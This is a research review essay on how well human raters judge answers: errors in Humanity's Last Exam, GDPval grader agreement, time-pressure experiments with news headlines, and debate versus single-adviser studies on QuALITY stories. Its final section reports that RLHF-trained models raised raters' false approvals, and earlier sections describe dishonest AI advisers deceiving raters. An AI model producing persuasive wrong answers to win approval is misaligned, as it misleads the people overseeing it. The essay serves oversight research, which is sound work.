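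### The five-minute rule

Reviewing questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, was closer to a rater's work. Each of the exam's 2,500 questions came with an official answer and a rationale, and reviewers looked at both before the organizers accepted the question. The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose questions in their own fields, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews.

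The organizers estimated that these reviews would take three to five minutes each. Reviewers didn't have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, later audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. The audit combined one of FutureHouse's own AI tools with independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

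One question was how long an opened single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, and the rationale cited a US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse concluded that the standard's one-hour limit applied to single-dose vials but not to ampules, which should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. A reviewer who only considered whether the rationale sounded right would probably have approved the answer.

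The organizers responded with their own audits. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They argue that this is normal for questions at this level, and note that doctors often disagree about complex health topics. The 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider closer to FutureHouse's approach.

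Neither way of counting is clearly better. Flagging a question after one expert objects lets in that expert's false alarms, while requiring more objections misses any error that only one expert noticed.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by in-house experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Among the biology and medicine questions that didn't pass this first check, 38.2% had a wrong official answer. If biology and medicine questions failed the check as often as the rest, 28% of all questions in those subjects would have a wrong official answer, which is close to FutureHouse's result.

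The team repaired another 1,143 questions, some of which only needed a better rationale, and left 689 unresolved. In some of the unresolved cases, the experts couldn't agree or lacked the specialist knowledge, so giving the same people more time might not have helped. But the 689 also include questions the team never tried to repair, because it attempted repairs only in fields where it could check answers reliably. The fields it left out make up about 22% of HLE.

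### Where the wrong answers came from

The five-minute rule can't have introduced the wrong answers in HLE, though it may have let them through. Ríos traces the high error rate to how the organizers selected questions, which were eligible only if leading AI models failed to answer them. This favors questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to have failed.

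The effect could be large. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 questions, or 19%, got through to human review. If just 5.4% of the attempts had wrong official answers and all of those got through, they would make up 29% of the questions reviewers saw. The real calculation is surely less simple, since some attempts were probably revisions of the same question. Still, a fairly ordinary error rate among contributors could have become a very high one before human review began. Prizes of up to $5,000 and the chance to coauthor the paper also gave contributors an incentive to get past the models.

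A longer review would probably have caught some of these errors. To catch the ampule error, a reviewer had to open the pharmacy standard and read it carefully, which might take ten or fifteen minutes. Extra time would help less with a question from a narrow specialty the reviewer didn't know. Nobody randomly assigned short and long reviews to the same questions, so the share of errors due to the rule is unknown. The rule also didn't stop reviewers from taking longer, and some may have.

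After HLE's release, Scale AI offered rewards for reporting major errors, particularly harder-to-notice ones. The errors FutureHouse found remained after this effort too. That isn't strong evidence that they were hard to find, because a public appeal doesn't guarantee that anyone with the right expertise will look at a given question.

### More than an hour per comparison

The graders for OpenAI's GDPval had both expertise and time. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected realistic work tasks from 44 occupations and had experts in each occupation compare the results without being told whether a person or an AI had produced them. Comparisons took over an hour on average, and a grader's first comparison on a given task averaged 109 minutes. The graders also wrote detailed justifications for their choices.

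To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a score H of 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is

A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie against a win counts as half agreement. The average was 70.8%. If two graders had flipped coins to choose a winner, they would have scored 50%. InstructGPT's labelers, who compared much shorter answers, agreed 72.6% of the time. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but long and careful grading by experts clearly doesn't guarantee high agreement.

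The average agreement between graders also depends on how often one side wins. Two graders who chose at random, each favoring the human's work 90% of the time, would agree 82% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win. High agreement in those cases is little evidence of whether the graders would catch a subtle error.

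### Error or taste

An agreement rate of 71% could have two different explanations. If every comparison had one right answer and the graders made independent mistakes, each would be right about 82% of the time. Or the graders might have noticed every fault but cared about different things.

Taste must account for some of it, because GDPval's graders often considered style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. A manager could reasonably prefer a clear, attractive report to a plain one with slightly better analysis.

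Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the AI's work was better. The most common verdict was that the AI's work was acceptable but not as good. Many of the original decisions may therefore have been close. But in about 29% of the ratings, the new expert considered the work unfit for use or even dangerous. A grader who prefers work like that is more likely to have missed a serious problem than to have different taste.

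Raters agree much more when they judge specific requirements one at a time. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters marked each criterion pass or fail and agreed 99.8% of the time by GDPval's measure. This suggests much of the disagreement in GDPval came from deciding how much each strength and weakness mattered. However, the tasks and raters were different, and any raters would mostly agree on criteria with obvious answers.

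A comparison within one group of experts avoids some of these problems. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts reviewed the same 85 exam questions. They agreed well on whether a question was phrased in the negative (a kappa of 0.75), which is plain from the wording. They hardly agreed at all on how well a question fitted the course's learning outcomes (0.09 on a similar scale), which requires judgment.

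Agreement on whether a question contained inconsistent numbers was only 0.49, though. Whether numbers are consistent is a matter of fact, so at least one expert must have been wrong whenever they disagreed. Some disagreement between experts that looks like a difference of opinion may come from errors that one of them overlooked.

The best way to tell a grader's error from a difference in judgment is to go back to the graders. GPQA used the experts' comments to find mistakes they admitted. GDPval's graders had already written down their reasons, so each could read the other's and say whether they had missed anything. A grader who hadn't noticed a wrong total in a spreadsheet made an error, and might have caught it with more time or a better procedure. If both graders saw the wrong total but disagreed about how much it mattered, another hour of checking wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

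## False news headlines: a fast answer followed by a slow one

False news headlines fall somewhere between honest mistakes and outputs optimized to persuade. Their writers usually want people to believe or share them, but haven't selected the most deceptive versions by testing them on the people who later judge them. Headlines are short, and fact-checkers have often checked which are true, so psychologists can collect thousands of judgments and control the time for each to the second.

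### Seven seconds and five dots

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether each of 16 political headlines from social media accurately described a real event. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and each half was split evenly between headlines that suited Republicans and ones that suited Democrats.

The main group judged each headline twice. They first memorized a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid, then had seven seconds to judge the headline while remembering the pattern. They then judged the same headline again with no deadline and no dots to remember. A comparison group judged each headline once, without either constraint. The experiment had 1,012 participants, and an earlier version with politically neutral headlines had another 623.

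In their second answers, people accepted fewer false headlines but about as many true ones. The published coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a headline fell by about a third for false headlines but only about 2% for true ones. Someone who accepted 25% of false headlines at first would have accepted about 19% the second time. If people had only become more suspicious, as many players of the Bad News game did, they would have rejected more true headlines too. The extra time also helped people tell true from false among the neutral headlines.

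Seeing each headline twice is unlikely to explain the whole effect, although it might prompt people to change their answers even if they don't think harder. The comparison group saw each headline only once and still told true headlines from false ones better than the main group did in its fast answers.

The fast answer also seems to have anchored the slow one. For neutral headlines and those that went against participants' politics, people who answered once without constraints did better than the main group did on its second try.

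The design has two weaknesses as a test of whether extra time helps. It removed the deadline and the memory task together, so either change could have caused the improvement. Seven seconds was also the average reading time in a pretest, so slower readers may not have finished the headline before they had to answer, and part of the apparent benefit of deliberation could come from reading the whole headline.

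### Measuring discrimination separately from caution

Later experiments used signal detection theory, which gives discrimination and caution separate scores. If H is the share of true headlines a person accepts and F is the share of false headlines they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell true from false, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to accept anything. For the imaginary rater who heard a stern warning about sloppy AI, d′ barely moves, from 1.09 to 1.06, while c rises from −0.29 to 0.14.

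By these measures, the two-response result probably reflects both better discrimination and slightly more caution. If someone accepts 60% of true headlines both times but cuts their acceptance of false ones from 25% to 19%, discrimination (d′) rises from 0.93 to 1.13 and caution (c) from 0.21 to 0.31.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, randomly assigned 760 Americans to judge 32 headlines with either a six-second limit or no limit. Participants had no memory task and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it. Participants without the limit were clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones (d′ of 1.44 against 1.17), but their bias toward answering "true" or "false" was about the same. People with more time did better on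 both true and false headlines, unlike in the two-response experiment.

In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke raise a different problem with the two-response experiment. Its false headlines always came with a dubious source and its true ones with a mainstream source, so extra time may only have helped people notice who had published the story. Gawronski and colleagues removed the sources, then asked some people for a first reaction within seven seconds and told others to read carefully and take as long as they liked. Among the 361 people who judged whether the headlines were true, the slower group was still better at telling true from false, but the difference accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. The slower condition also made people slightly more cautious.

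Another 369 people said whether they would share each headline. They were much worse at separating true headlines from false ones, and slowing down made no significant difference. People can evidently judge whether something is true and still make little use of that judgment when asked about something else. Raters who only say which of two answers they prefer could have the same problem.

*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) limited the time for reading instead of the time for answering. For two weeks, 110 students received three news items a day on their phones, shortly after publication. Each item was genuine, either in its original wording or paraphrased by AI, or was a false version written by GPT-4. Sometimes the item disappeared after seven seconds, but students could then take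 as long as they wanted to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. Under this limit, they rated false items 0.22 points higher, while their ratings of true items didn't change significantly. The gap between true and false items shrank by about a quarter, despite the unlimited time to answer.

One experiment that restricted memory instead of time found no effect. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, had 634 people in Chile, mostly students, judge headlines about COVID-19. Holding a five-digit number in mind barely changed their d′ (2.76, compared with 2.78 without the number). However, the headlines were so easy that participants accepted fewer than one false headline in ten, which left little room for the memory task to do harm. Participants also took 0.7 seconds longer per headline when they had a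 number to remember, which may have made up for the distraction. The result is therefore at most weak evidence that the deadline mattered more than the dots in the two-response experiment.

### Whether thinking helps people rationalize

Some psychologists expect deliberation to make political judgments worse because they think people use careful thought to defend their side. If so, more time should make people accept more headlines that suit their politics and reject more that don't, whether or not the headlines are true. The evidence includes studies in which people who were good with numbers were more politically divided over climate change and gun control. If the same were true of raters, extra time would help them better justify answers they already preferred.

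Bago and colleagues tested this prediction. Participants favored headlines that suited their politics, but about equally in their fast and slow answers. The estimated change was close to zero (0.004 in log odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.17), although a modest change in either direction remains possible. Sultan and colleagues and Gawronski and colleagues also found no significant effect of time on political bias. In Gawronski and colleagues' experiment, the bias was far larger than the effect of extra time on telling true headlines from false ones.

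The objection has more support when researchers compare people instead of time limits. The meta-analysis *Susceptibility to online misinformation* combined 31 studies and found that people with stronger analytical skills were better at telling true news from false, but were also more inclined to accept news that fitted their politics. Sultan and colleagues saw a similar link between analytical skill and political bias in people without a time limit. The link wasn't clear in those with a limit, but the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

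Differences in knowledge may also explain part of political bias, but not all of it. Democrats and Republicans read different news, so they may have good reasons to find different claims plausible. But ScienceUpFirst's *Understanding partisan bias in judgments of misinformation* describes an experiment in which 1,400 Americans more readily accepted information that suited a group the researchers had assigned them to.

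### Seconds, not minutes

These experiments support giving people more than six or seven seconds to judge a headline. They offer almost no evidence about whether taking minutes helps, because people with unlimited time rarely took that long. In a pilot for Sultan and colleagues' experiment, half of the untimed answers came within 6.9 seconds. In the main experiment, about 98% of untimed answers took a minute or less. The accuracy gain of three percentage points therefore came from a small amount of extra time, or from not having a countdown on the screen.

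Accuracy may well level off early for headlines, because once someone has read one and compared it with what they know, there isn't much more to examine. People without a time limit still misjudged more than a quarter of Sultan and colleagues' headlines, and studying each one for five minutes probably wouldn't have fixed most of those errors. This is a guess, since nobody in these experiments had to think for that long.

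### Looking things up

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested one use of extra time, searching online, in five experiments with popular news articles. Six professional fact-checkers supplied the gold labels. In the first and last experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some people to search before judging. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

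| Experiment | Change in share of false articles rated true (percentage points) | Change in share of true articles rated true (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Articles under two days old | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same person before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
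| 5. Google search required and recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more willing to believe both true and false articles. The gap in belief between the two widened slightly in the first and last experiments and narrowed in the other three, so there is no sign of a consistent gain in discrimination. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had rated a false article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false.

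In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded the search results. The increase in false approvals was concentrated among people whose results included more unreliable news sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more or less likely to believe the false article than people who didn't search. The researchers didn't randomly assign the results, so differences between the people searching could explain some of this pattern.

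The wording of people's searches also seemed to matter. When they searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that put "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered". An AI rater who pastes a suspicious sentence into a search engine could likewise find pages that repeat the claim instead of evidence that tests it.

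Looking things up can still work well when there is a specific, authoritative source, such as the pharmacy standard that would have exposed the wrong answer about ampules in Humanity's Last Exam. Supplying the evidence may also be safer than telling people to find it. In *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, people were better at telling true news from false when they could see the full article instead of only the headline and opening, or when they could see its source. Belief in both true and false news again rose when people were encouraged to search online.

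### From headlines to explanations

Quick reflection is unusually well suited to headlines. Readers can often reject a false headline because it conflicts with what they already know, and a headline contains no argument to overcome their doubts. When an AI's answer contains a subtle error, the rater may know little about the topic, and the answer may include a persuasive argument for the wrong conclusion.

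*Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2022) used a similar design with longer texts. Participants read explanations of events, which were official accounts, conspiracy theories or "refutations" that raised doubts about the official account without offering another. The researchers compared fast answers given during a memory task with those of people who answered without constraints.

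The first experiment, with 1,028 people, used well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were fake. The fast group had 31 to 62 seconds per explanation, depending on its length. Extra time didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell official accounts from conspiracy theories, perhaps because they had already made up their minds about these events. Half a minute or more may also have been enough time to think.

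The second experiment, with 1,000 people, used more obscure theories, such as the claim that ecoterrorists blew up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Participants read the background at their own pace, and the fast group then had about 15 seconds for the explanation. This time, people without constraints were better at telling official accounts from conspiracy theories. In a later analysis, the improvement appeared only among the quarter of participants most inclined to believe in conspiracies and the quarter least inclined, which is hard to explain.

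Extra time didn't significantly help with refutations in either experiment. According to the refutation about the oil rig, the government had sent SWAT teams to the site, and it never does this for natural catastrophes. A reader who knows nothing about SWAT deployments can't check that claim by thinking harder. In the second experiment, the estimated benefit was 0.06 standard deviations for refutations and 0.16 for conspiracy theories, but the confidence intervals overlap, so extra time may have helped with both.

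## Questions about long stories: time limits, one-sided advice and debate

Extra time should help raters more when they have a source to read than when they only have a claim to think about. Researchers have tested this with questions about long stories. The answers are in the text but take a while to find, and because the plots are fictional, hardly anyone knows the answers beforehand.

### Forty-five seconds with a story

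Most of these experiments draw on 6,737 multiple-choice questions that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced in *QuALITY*. Each question has four possible answers and is about a text of 1,500 to 6,000 words, usually a science fiction story. Wen and colleagues used these questions to study RLHF.

Five people answered each question under a time limit. They read the question and the answer options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose. Other people read the whole text without a time limit and answered every question about it. Pang and colleagues labeled a question hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong, and they paid the question writers a bonus for hard questions. About half of the questions were labeled hard.

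On the hard questions, untimed readers were right 89% of the time. The researchers chose these questions because hurried readers had failed them. At most two of the five hurried readers were right about any one question, so their average was no higher than 40%. Because the questions were selected this way, the gap of at least 49 percentage points can't be attributed to the time limit alone.

Some of those failures were bad luck. If five hurried readers answer each question and each has an even chance of being right, chance alone will make most of them wrong on half of the questions. On that half, the readers average 31% correct. A new group of equally hurried readers would average 50% on the same questions, a gain of 19 points with no extra time.

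A fairer comparison uses all the questions. The hurried readers earned 20 cents for each correct answer and averaged $1.03 per batch of ten, so they were right about half the time. The majority answer of three untimed readers was right 93.5% of the time. Three readers who were each right 85% of the time would produce a majority answer about that accurate if their errors were independent. Pang and colleagues had also dropped questions that untimed readers found unclear, and the bonus encouraged writers to write questions that were hard to answer by skimming. Even so, the gain for a single reader was probably around 35 percentage points, far more than in any of the experiments on headlines.

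The untimed readers spent an estimated 50 to 60 minutes on a text and its 20 questions. That is about three minutes per question, because they had to read the text only once. Companies could likewise save time by having each rater judge many outputs about the same document.

### Time limits with and without arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) varied both time and persuasion in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They took questions from an early version of QuALITY and kept only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer for each. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quoted snippets as evidence. Writers earned 10 cents each time a rater chose a right answer they had argued for, and 50 cents for a wrong one. The arguments for wrong answers were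 therefore optimized to persuade, though the writers had only their own skill to rely on.

In the main study, 194 raters had up to 90 seconds with each story. They saw the story alone, the story with snippets supporting each answer, or the story with both snippets and arguments. Clicking on a snippet took them to that part of the story.

| What raters saw | Median time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 69 seconds | 68.0% |
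| Story and snippets | 54 seconds | 73.3% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 57 seconds | 71.7% |

The accuracy figures are for the largest group of questions, about half of the total. Accuracy on the other questions followed the same order.

Snippets made raters about five points more accurate and 15 seconds faster. Adding the arguments didn't help and may have done slight harm. Every ten extra words in an argument made raters about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, even though arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. In a follow-up survey, raters who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

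Parrish and colleagues had tested different time limits in a pilot with another 55 raters. In the first round, everyone had 60 seconds. Several raters said this was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions in the second round. In the third round, the limit was 90 seconds for half of the questions and 120 for the rest. The longer limits made almost no difference to accuracy. The small gain came mainly from raters who saw only the story, and accuracy was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90.

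The differences in the pilot are too small to settle whether extra time helps less against persuasion. Time helped most when nobody was defending the wrong answer, which is consistent with that idea, but the raters who saw only the story also had no snippets. They needed time to find the relevant passage themselves, while the others could click straight to it. Isolating the effect of persuasion would require comparing raters who saw only snippets with raters who saw the same snippets and arguments.

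The pilot also provides little evidence about longer periods. Raters in the main study typically finished in under 70 seconds when they had 90, so most did not need 120. The limits rose from round to round, while raters gained practice and writers learned which of their arguments had worked. Only comparisons within a round separate the effect of time from these changes, and no round compared 60 seconds with 120.

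Reading a 5,000-word story takes about 20 minutes, so a rater with two minutes can do little more than skim. Accuracy may level off once raters have found what they can by skimming, then rise again if they read the whole story. A researcher who fitted the usual time-accuracy curve to limits of up to two minutes might put the ceiling at around 70%. Yet Pang and colleagues' untimed readers got nearly nine in ten hard questions right, even though they had four answers to choose from instead of two.

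Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed to help because neither side answered the other, so they added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Raters still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

### One adviser or two opponents

Raters who can skim the story may have little reason to rely on arguments about it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) kept the story from the raters, who saw only the arguments and the passages the arguers chose to quote. The software marked genuine quotations, so arguers could not pass off invented ones. Raters had no time limit, could ask questions, and decided after each round whether to continue.

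In the debates, one person argued for the right answer and another for the wrong one. In the one-sided version, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for an answer picked at random. The adviser could write twice as much per round as each debater, so both formats allowed the same amount of text.

| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' accuracy | 74% | 84% |
| Average rounds | 4.0 | 2.7 |
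| Characters of argument and quotation | about 4,000 | about 3,600 |
| Share of the story quoted | 5.8% | 3.5% |

Each character count is the average number of rounds multiplied by the average number of characters per round. Debates had 68% as many rounds as the one-sided sessions, which matches the figure Michael and colleagues give for their relative length. But debaters wrote more in each round, so raters had only about 11% less to read. Either amount takes less than three minutes to read at a normal pace, though raters also spent time writing questions and thinking.

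Raters with one adviser therefore read slightly more, saw more of the story and still did worse. This doesn't prove that extra rounds hurt them, because raters may have kept going when they were unsure. The problem was dishonest advisers, who deceived raters 40% of the time. If half of the advisers were honest, raters with an honest adviser must have been right about 88% of the time, slightly more often than in the debates.

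Raters also gave a probability for each answer, and the researchers scored them with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A rater who was immediately certain and right would score 0. One who immediately gave each answer a 50% chance would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for one adviser. Even without the charge for extra rounds, the average with one adviser would have been slightly worse than −1. Those raters were usually right but often too confident when wrong, which the formula punishes severely. A rater who gives the right answer a 5% chance scores about −4.3. On average, by this measure, they would have done better to admit complete ignorance at the start than to question the adviser for four rounds.

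The comparison has some weaknesses. Only 19 people took part, including 12 student debaters and six members of the research team. The one-sided sessions began months after the debates, and the group of participants had changed by then. After the researchers adjusted for differences between raters, the advantage of debate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Debate also had no advantage when GPT-4 supplied the arguments. Raters were right 78% of the time in those debates and 80% of the time with a single GPT-4 adviser. An opponent wasn't much use because GPT-4 was already bad at misleading raters, who did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

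### Keeping the length the same

AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the system used the one that an AI model rated most persuasive. Debate and one-sided advice both lasted three rounds and had the same 900-word total limit, so longer text can't explain any advantage.

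Twenty-one trained raters answered 47 hard QuALITY questions without seeing the stories. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after one-sided advice. In a separate experiment, raters who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of rating for 6,476 judgments across the project, or over nine minutes each. Letting raters question the debaters didn't improve accuracy.

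More persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Persuasive skill helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, whereas it helped single advisers more when they argued for the wrong one.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people who may already have had opinions. Thirty-four people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics judged whether claims about the disease were true, discussed them with one or two AI advisers, then judged them again. Discussions had three rounds whether there were one or two advisers, and tasks took about 11 minutes on average. The separate results below for right and wrong advisers are calculated from the published figures.

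| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

A single adviser moved people about as far from the truth when it was wrong as toward the truth when it was right. Minutes of discussion made people more accurate only if the adviser was right, and they had no reliable way of knowing whether it was. Debate improved accuracy less than good advice did, but the improvement didn't depend on getting an adviser that was right.

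Debate outperformed a single adviser by about 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views and by five among skeptics. The difference for skeptics could have been due to chance (p = 0.2). People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with one-sided advice, compared with 9% of sessions with debate. Generally accurate views about COVID-19 evidently didn't protect people from a persuasive argument about a specific claim.

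### Longer thought or missing evidence

An opponent might help only because raters think longer when there is one. None of these three experiments had a group that spent the same time thinking alone, so they can't fully rule this out. However, Khan and colleagues' debates beat one-sided advice with the same amount of text, and Michael and colleagues' debates did so with slightly less text.

The raters' mistakes provide more evidence. Both teams read the transcripts of sessions in which the rater chose the wrong answer, then listed the causes of each mistake. A mistake could have more than one cause.

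| Share of mistakes | Michael and colleagues: one adviser | Michael and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: one adviser | Khan and colleagues: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Rater overlooked something | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |

Most mistakes with one adviser happened because the rater never saw the passage that would have shown the answer was wrong. Thinking longer about the other passages wouldn't have revealed it. An opposing debater who has read the story can quote that passage, though honest debaters often failed to.

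More careful reading could have helped when the rater overlooked something. Fixing every such mistake would have raised accuracy from 88% to about 91% in Khan and colleagues' debates, and from 84% to about 90% in Michael and colleagues' debates. The possible gains with one adviser are similar, at two to five points, so perfect attention in both formats would have left most of the ten-point gap. These estimates depend on researchers' judgments about why someone made a mistake, which are easier to make when the right answer is known.

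Some raters should have continued longer. Judging by the published percentages, raters made 24 mistakes in Michael and colleagues' 154 debates. In six of these, the rater stopped after the first round, before either debater could answer the other. In two more, the rater changed sides and stopped immediately. If another round had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen to about 90%. The real gain would probably have been smaller, since some raters could also have abandoned a right answer after another round. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations, which would add a little time where a rater seems most likely to need it.

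Adding rounds to every debate seems less useful. Khan and colleagues tested up to six rounds with AI judges. In debates, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and weaker judges then got worse. With only one adviser, accuracy improved with more rounds because the judges became less inclined to trust wrong advice. Questioning can partly make up for a missing opponent but seems to add little when there is one.

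This result also makes it less clear how much rebuttal helps. In the first round, both debaters write their arguments without seeing the other's, so neither has pointed out a flaw in the other's case. If AI judges do about as well at that stage, most of the benefit may come from having evidence for both answers. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges were much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that snippets helped human raters but arguments didn't.

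A fairer baseline for debate would let raters hear two advisers, one for each answer, who don't respond to each other. Comparing debate with a single adviser who is wrong half the time makes debate look better than a comparison with two advisers would. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study that found this two-adviser format, called double consultancy, the strongest of the alternatives to debate.

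Rebuttal probably still matters for some questions. In 21% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and 26% of those in Khan and colleagues', the honest debater had failed to respond properly to the other side. AI judges may also be a poor guide to how people use rebuttals. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people improve their judgments after a debate in a way that weaker models don't.

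### When an opponent may not be enough

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 theory of debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Stories suit debate well because one quotation can often refute a false claim. Raters in Michael and colleagues' debates needed to see only 3.5% of the story on average. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different plot, and a rater who hasn't read the story would have no way to tell.

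Some wrong arguments have no single passage that refutes them. In earlier debates about physics, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, though neither could say which step it was in. Michael and colleagues saw little of this in debates about stories. It could be a more serious problem with long technical answers, where a rater might spend an hour on such an argument and still be unable to tell it from a sound one.

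Debaters also sometimes argue poorly, so adding raters can help even when adding rounds doesn't. When Khan and colleagues pooled the judgments of up to six raters per question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each rater had read a newly generated debate, so a better argument in one could offset a weak argument in another. But at nine minutes per judgment, six raters would need nearly an hour in total for each question.

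Raters in these experiments also chose between two answers, knowing that one was right. People who rate AI outputs often see a single answer, with no opponent assigned to challenge it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to this situation. Debate also helped there, when a weaker judge gave a stronger model's answer a label of the kind that developers use as a reward in training.

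## Models trained to win the approval of hurried raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF produces persuasive wrong answers when nobody is assigned to defend them, as somebody was in the debates about stories. They trained models on proxies for human approval, then gave people a few minutes per item to judge outputs from before and after training.

### Three stand-ins for a rater

The story task used QuALITY questions with two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, another model wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of difficult coding exercises. Both models were small. The story model was first trained to imitate human arguments from Michael and colleagues' debates, and the programming model was first trained to imitate correct human solutions.

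Wen and colleagues then trained the story model in two runs. One used a task-specific reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about stories, taken from Khan and colleagues' experiments. The other used a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and choose the better of two answers.

There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated the way people check code. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with a rater's, close to the 0.63 between two raters. The correlation between a rater's verdicts and the gold labels for correctness was lower, at 0.49, so a rater's approval was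 a better sign that a program passed the two easiest tests than that it was correct.

None of these rewards came from the people who later judged the outputs, so a trained model could mislead those people only through weaknesses they shared with its reward. Not all of the rewards came from people in a hurry. Khan and colleagues' raters had no time limit, though they couldn't read the stories. Wen and colleagues say that visitors to Chatbot Arena may spend only about a minute on a comparison.

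### More approvals without more correct answers

The researchers hired 45 people to judge the story answers and kept the 35 who did well enough in a practice round, dismissing several who agreed with whatever the model wrote. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. To judge the programs, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. Raters had three minutes per story question, with the full story on screen, or ten minutes per program, with a tool for running their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

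| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approvals after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in approvals of all outputs (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

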